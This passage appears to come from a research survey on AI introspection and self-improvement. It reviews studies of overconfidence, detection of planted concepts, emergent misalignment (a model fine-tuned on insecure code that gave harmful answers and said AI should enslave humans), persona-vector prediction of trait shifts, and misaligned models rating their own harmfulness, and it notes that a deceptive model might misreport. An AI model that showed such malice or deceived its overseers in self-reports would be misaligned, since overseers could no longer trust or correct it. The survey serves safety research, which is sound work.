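Models can also predict whether they will succeed at a task. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at judging their own answers and the limits of their knowledge (cited in Zhang et al.). In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), however, Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

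A self-improving AI's tasks get harder as it improves. If its ability to judge them stays the same, it will waste a growing share of its effort on attempts that fail, or accept results it should have checked.

#### Detecting planted concepts

It is hard to tell whether a model that describes its own thoughts is observing them or repeating what people write about theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by planting a known thought in the model. He recorded a Claude model's activity when it read a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then named the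 concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. The planted concepts didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed.

Low detection rates may partly reflect models' reluctance to report what they detect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points. Detection also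 depends on the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model noticed 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

Results on whether more capable models do better are mixed. Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable of Lindsey's nine models, did best. Among the other seven, more capable models did not reliably do better, and how Anthropic had trained them to behave made a large difference. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows a steadier improvement on an easier task, in which models compare the strength of planted concepts. Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion weights were right roughly 85%, 90% and 95% of the time.

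These results are unusual because the model examines itself, so the examiner and its subject grow together. In the Gemma tests, self-knowledge more than kept up with model size. But the question stayed the same as the models grew, and a larger model has many more internal states that someone might need to ask about.

### A side effect that researchers did not expect

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of a narrow change with broad effects. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which requests for code were answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to those questions.

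The team then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on these examples didn't make the model broadly harmful, even though the answers contained the same kind of code. The effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A designer who looked only at the code would have seen no difference between the two sets of examples.

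Betley's team had found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is direct evidence that researchers can fail to foresee side effects, though it covers only one finding and only people's foresight in early 2025.

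A small trial might not have helped, because GPT-4o mini showed almost none of the effect when trained on the same data. Other researchers later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights by training them on harmful advice, so researchers can use small trials to spot it in advance once they know what to look for.

### Predicting side effects before training

Later in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere developed a way to predict some of these effects from the training data. In *Persona Vectors*, they found directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. To test a set of training data, they calculated

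shift = average of (a_data − a_own) · v

where v is the direction for a trait, a_data is the model's internal activity on an answer in the data, and a_own is its activity on the answer it would have given itself. A large positive shift means that the data would teach the model to answer with more of the trait than it has now.

This number predicted fairly well how much each trait would increase after training. It also identified individual examples likely to cause trouble, including some that a text-based filter had missed. A self-improving AI could run this check before any training. Because the check uses the model's internal activity, understanding that activity better should improve the predictions.

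The method's main weakness is that someone has to name a trait before it can be measured. Someone who didn't foresee that training on insecure code might make a model malicious would not have thought to measure malice. A self-improver could measure thousands of traits as a precaution, but it would still need to list them. The team tested the method on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, so its accuracy on leading models is unknown.

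Another option is to train the model and then ask it what has changed. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings closely matched their behavior. This self-knowledge increased with the models' capacity. Asking the model is an easy test that replaces foresight, but a model that had learned to deceive might not answer honestly.

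### Descriptions that a designer can use

A description of a model's workings is useful for design only if it helps someone predict what a change will do. A designer who knows that a neuron responds to dates can't predict from that alone what will happen if training weakens it, because the neuron may do other things or other neurons may take over its function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even after correctly identifying a mechanism and confirming that it causes a behaviour, researchers may be unable to control that behaviour reliably. A fix that works in one model may also fail in another.

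Editing weights is a stricter test of understanding than explaining them. *WeightBench* (2026) found that models could write small working networks from scratch but lacked the precision to repair existing networks without damaging other abilities. This is the side-effect problem in the directed-step model, where a designer can know which direction to move and still do more harm than good.

A successful edit isn't proof of understanding either. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may have found the edit by searching. A test can distinguish understanding from search by requiring a prediction of the edit's effect before any edit is tried. Li's experiment with replaced activity and the work on persona vectors both tested predictions made in advance. Most neuron descriptions and reports of planted concepts show only that a model can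 describe what is already in a network.

### The ratio nobody has measured

The studies differ in which side of the comparison they vary:

| Test | Explainer | Thing explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing neurons | Stronger | The same | Scores rise slowly |
| Describing neurons | The same | Larger | Scores fall sharply |
| Identifying small networks from their weights | Stronger | The same | Scores rise quickly |
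| Comparing planted concepts, Gemma | Larger | Larger, since each model examines itself | Scores rise |
| Noticing planted concepts, Claude | Stronger | Stronger, since each model examines itself | Best in the newest models, otherwise no clear trend |

Only the last two rows compare understanding with complexity as both grow, and they cover a tiny part of what a designer needs to know. Li and colleagues leave the effects of the explainer's capacity and the explained model's complexity to future work.

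For self-improvement, the important measure is the share of a successor's side effects that its designer predicts before training. Suppose a change to one version affects 100 kinds of behaviour, and the designer predicts 60 of those effects. A change to the next version affects 300 kinds, and a better designer predicts 150. The second designer predicts two and a half times as many effects, but the share predicted falls from 60% to 50%, and the number of unpredicted effects rises from 40 to 150.
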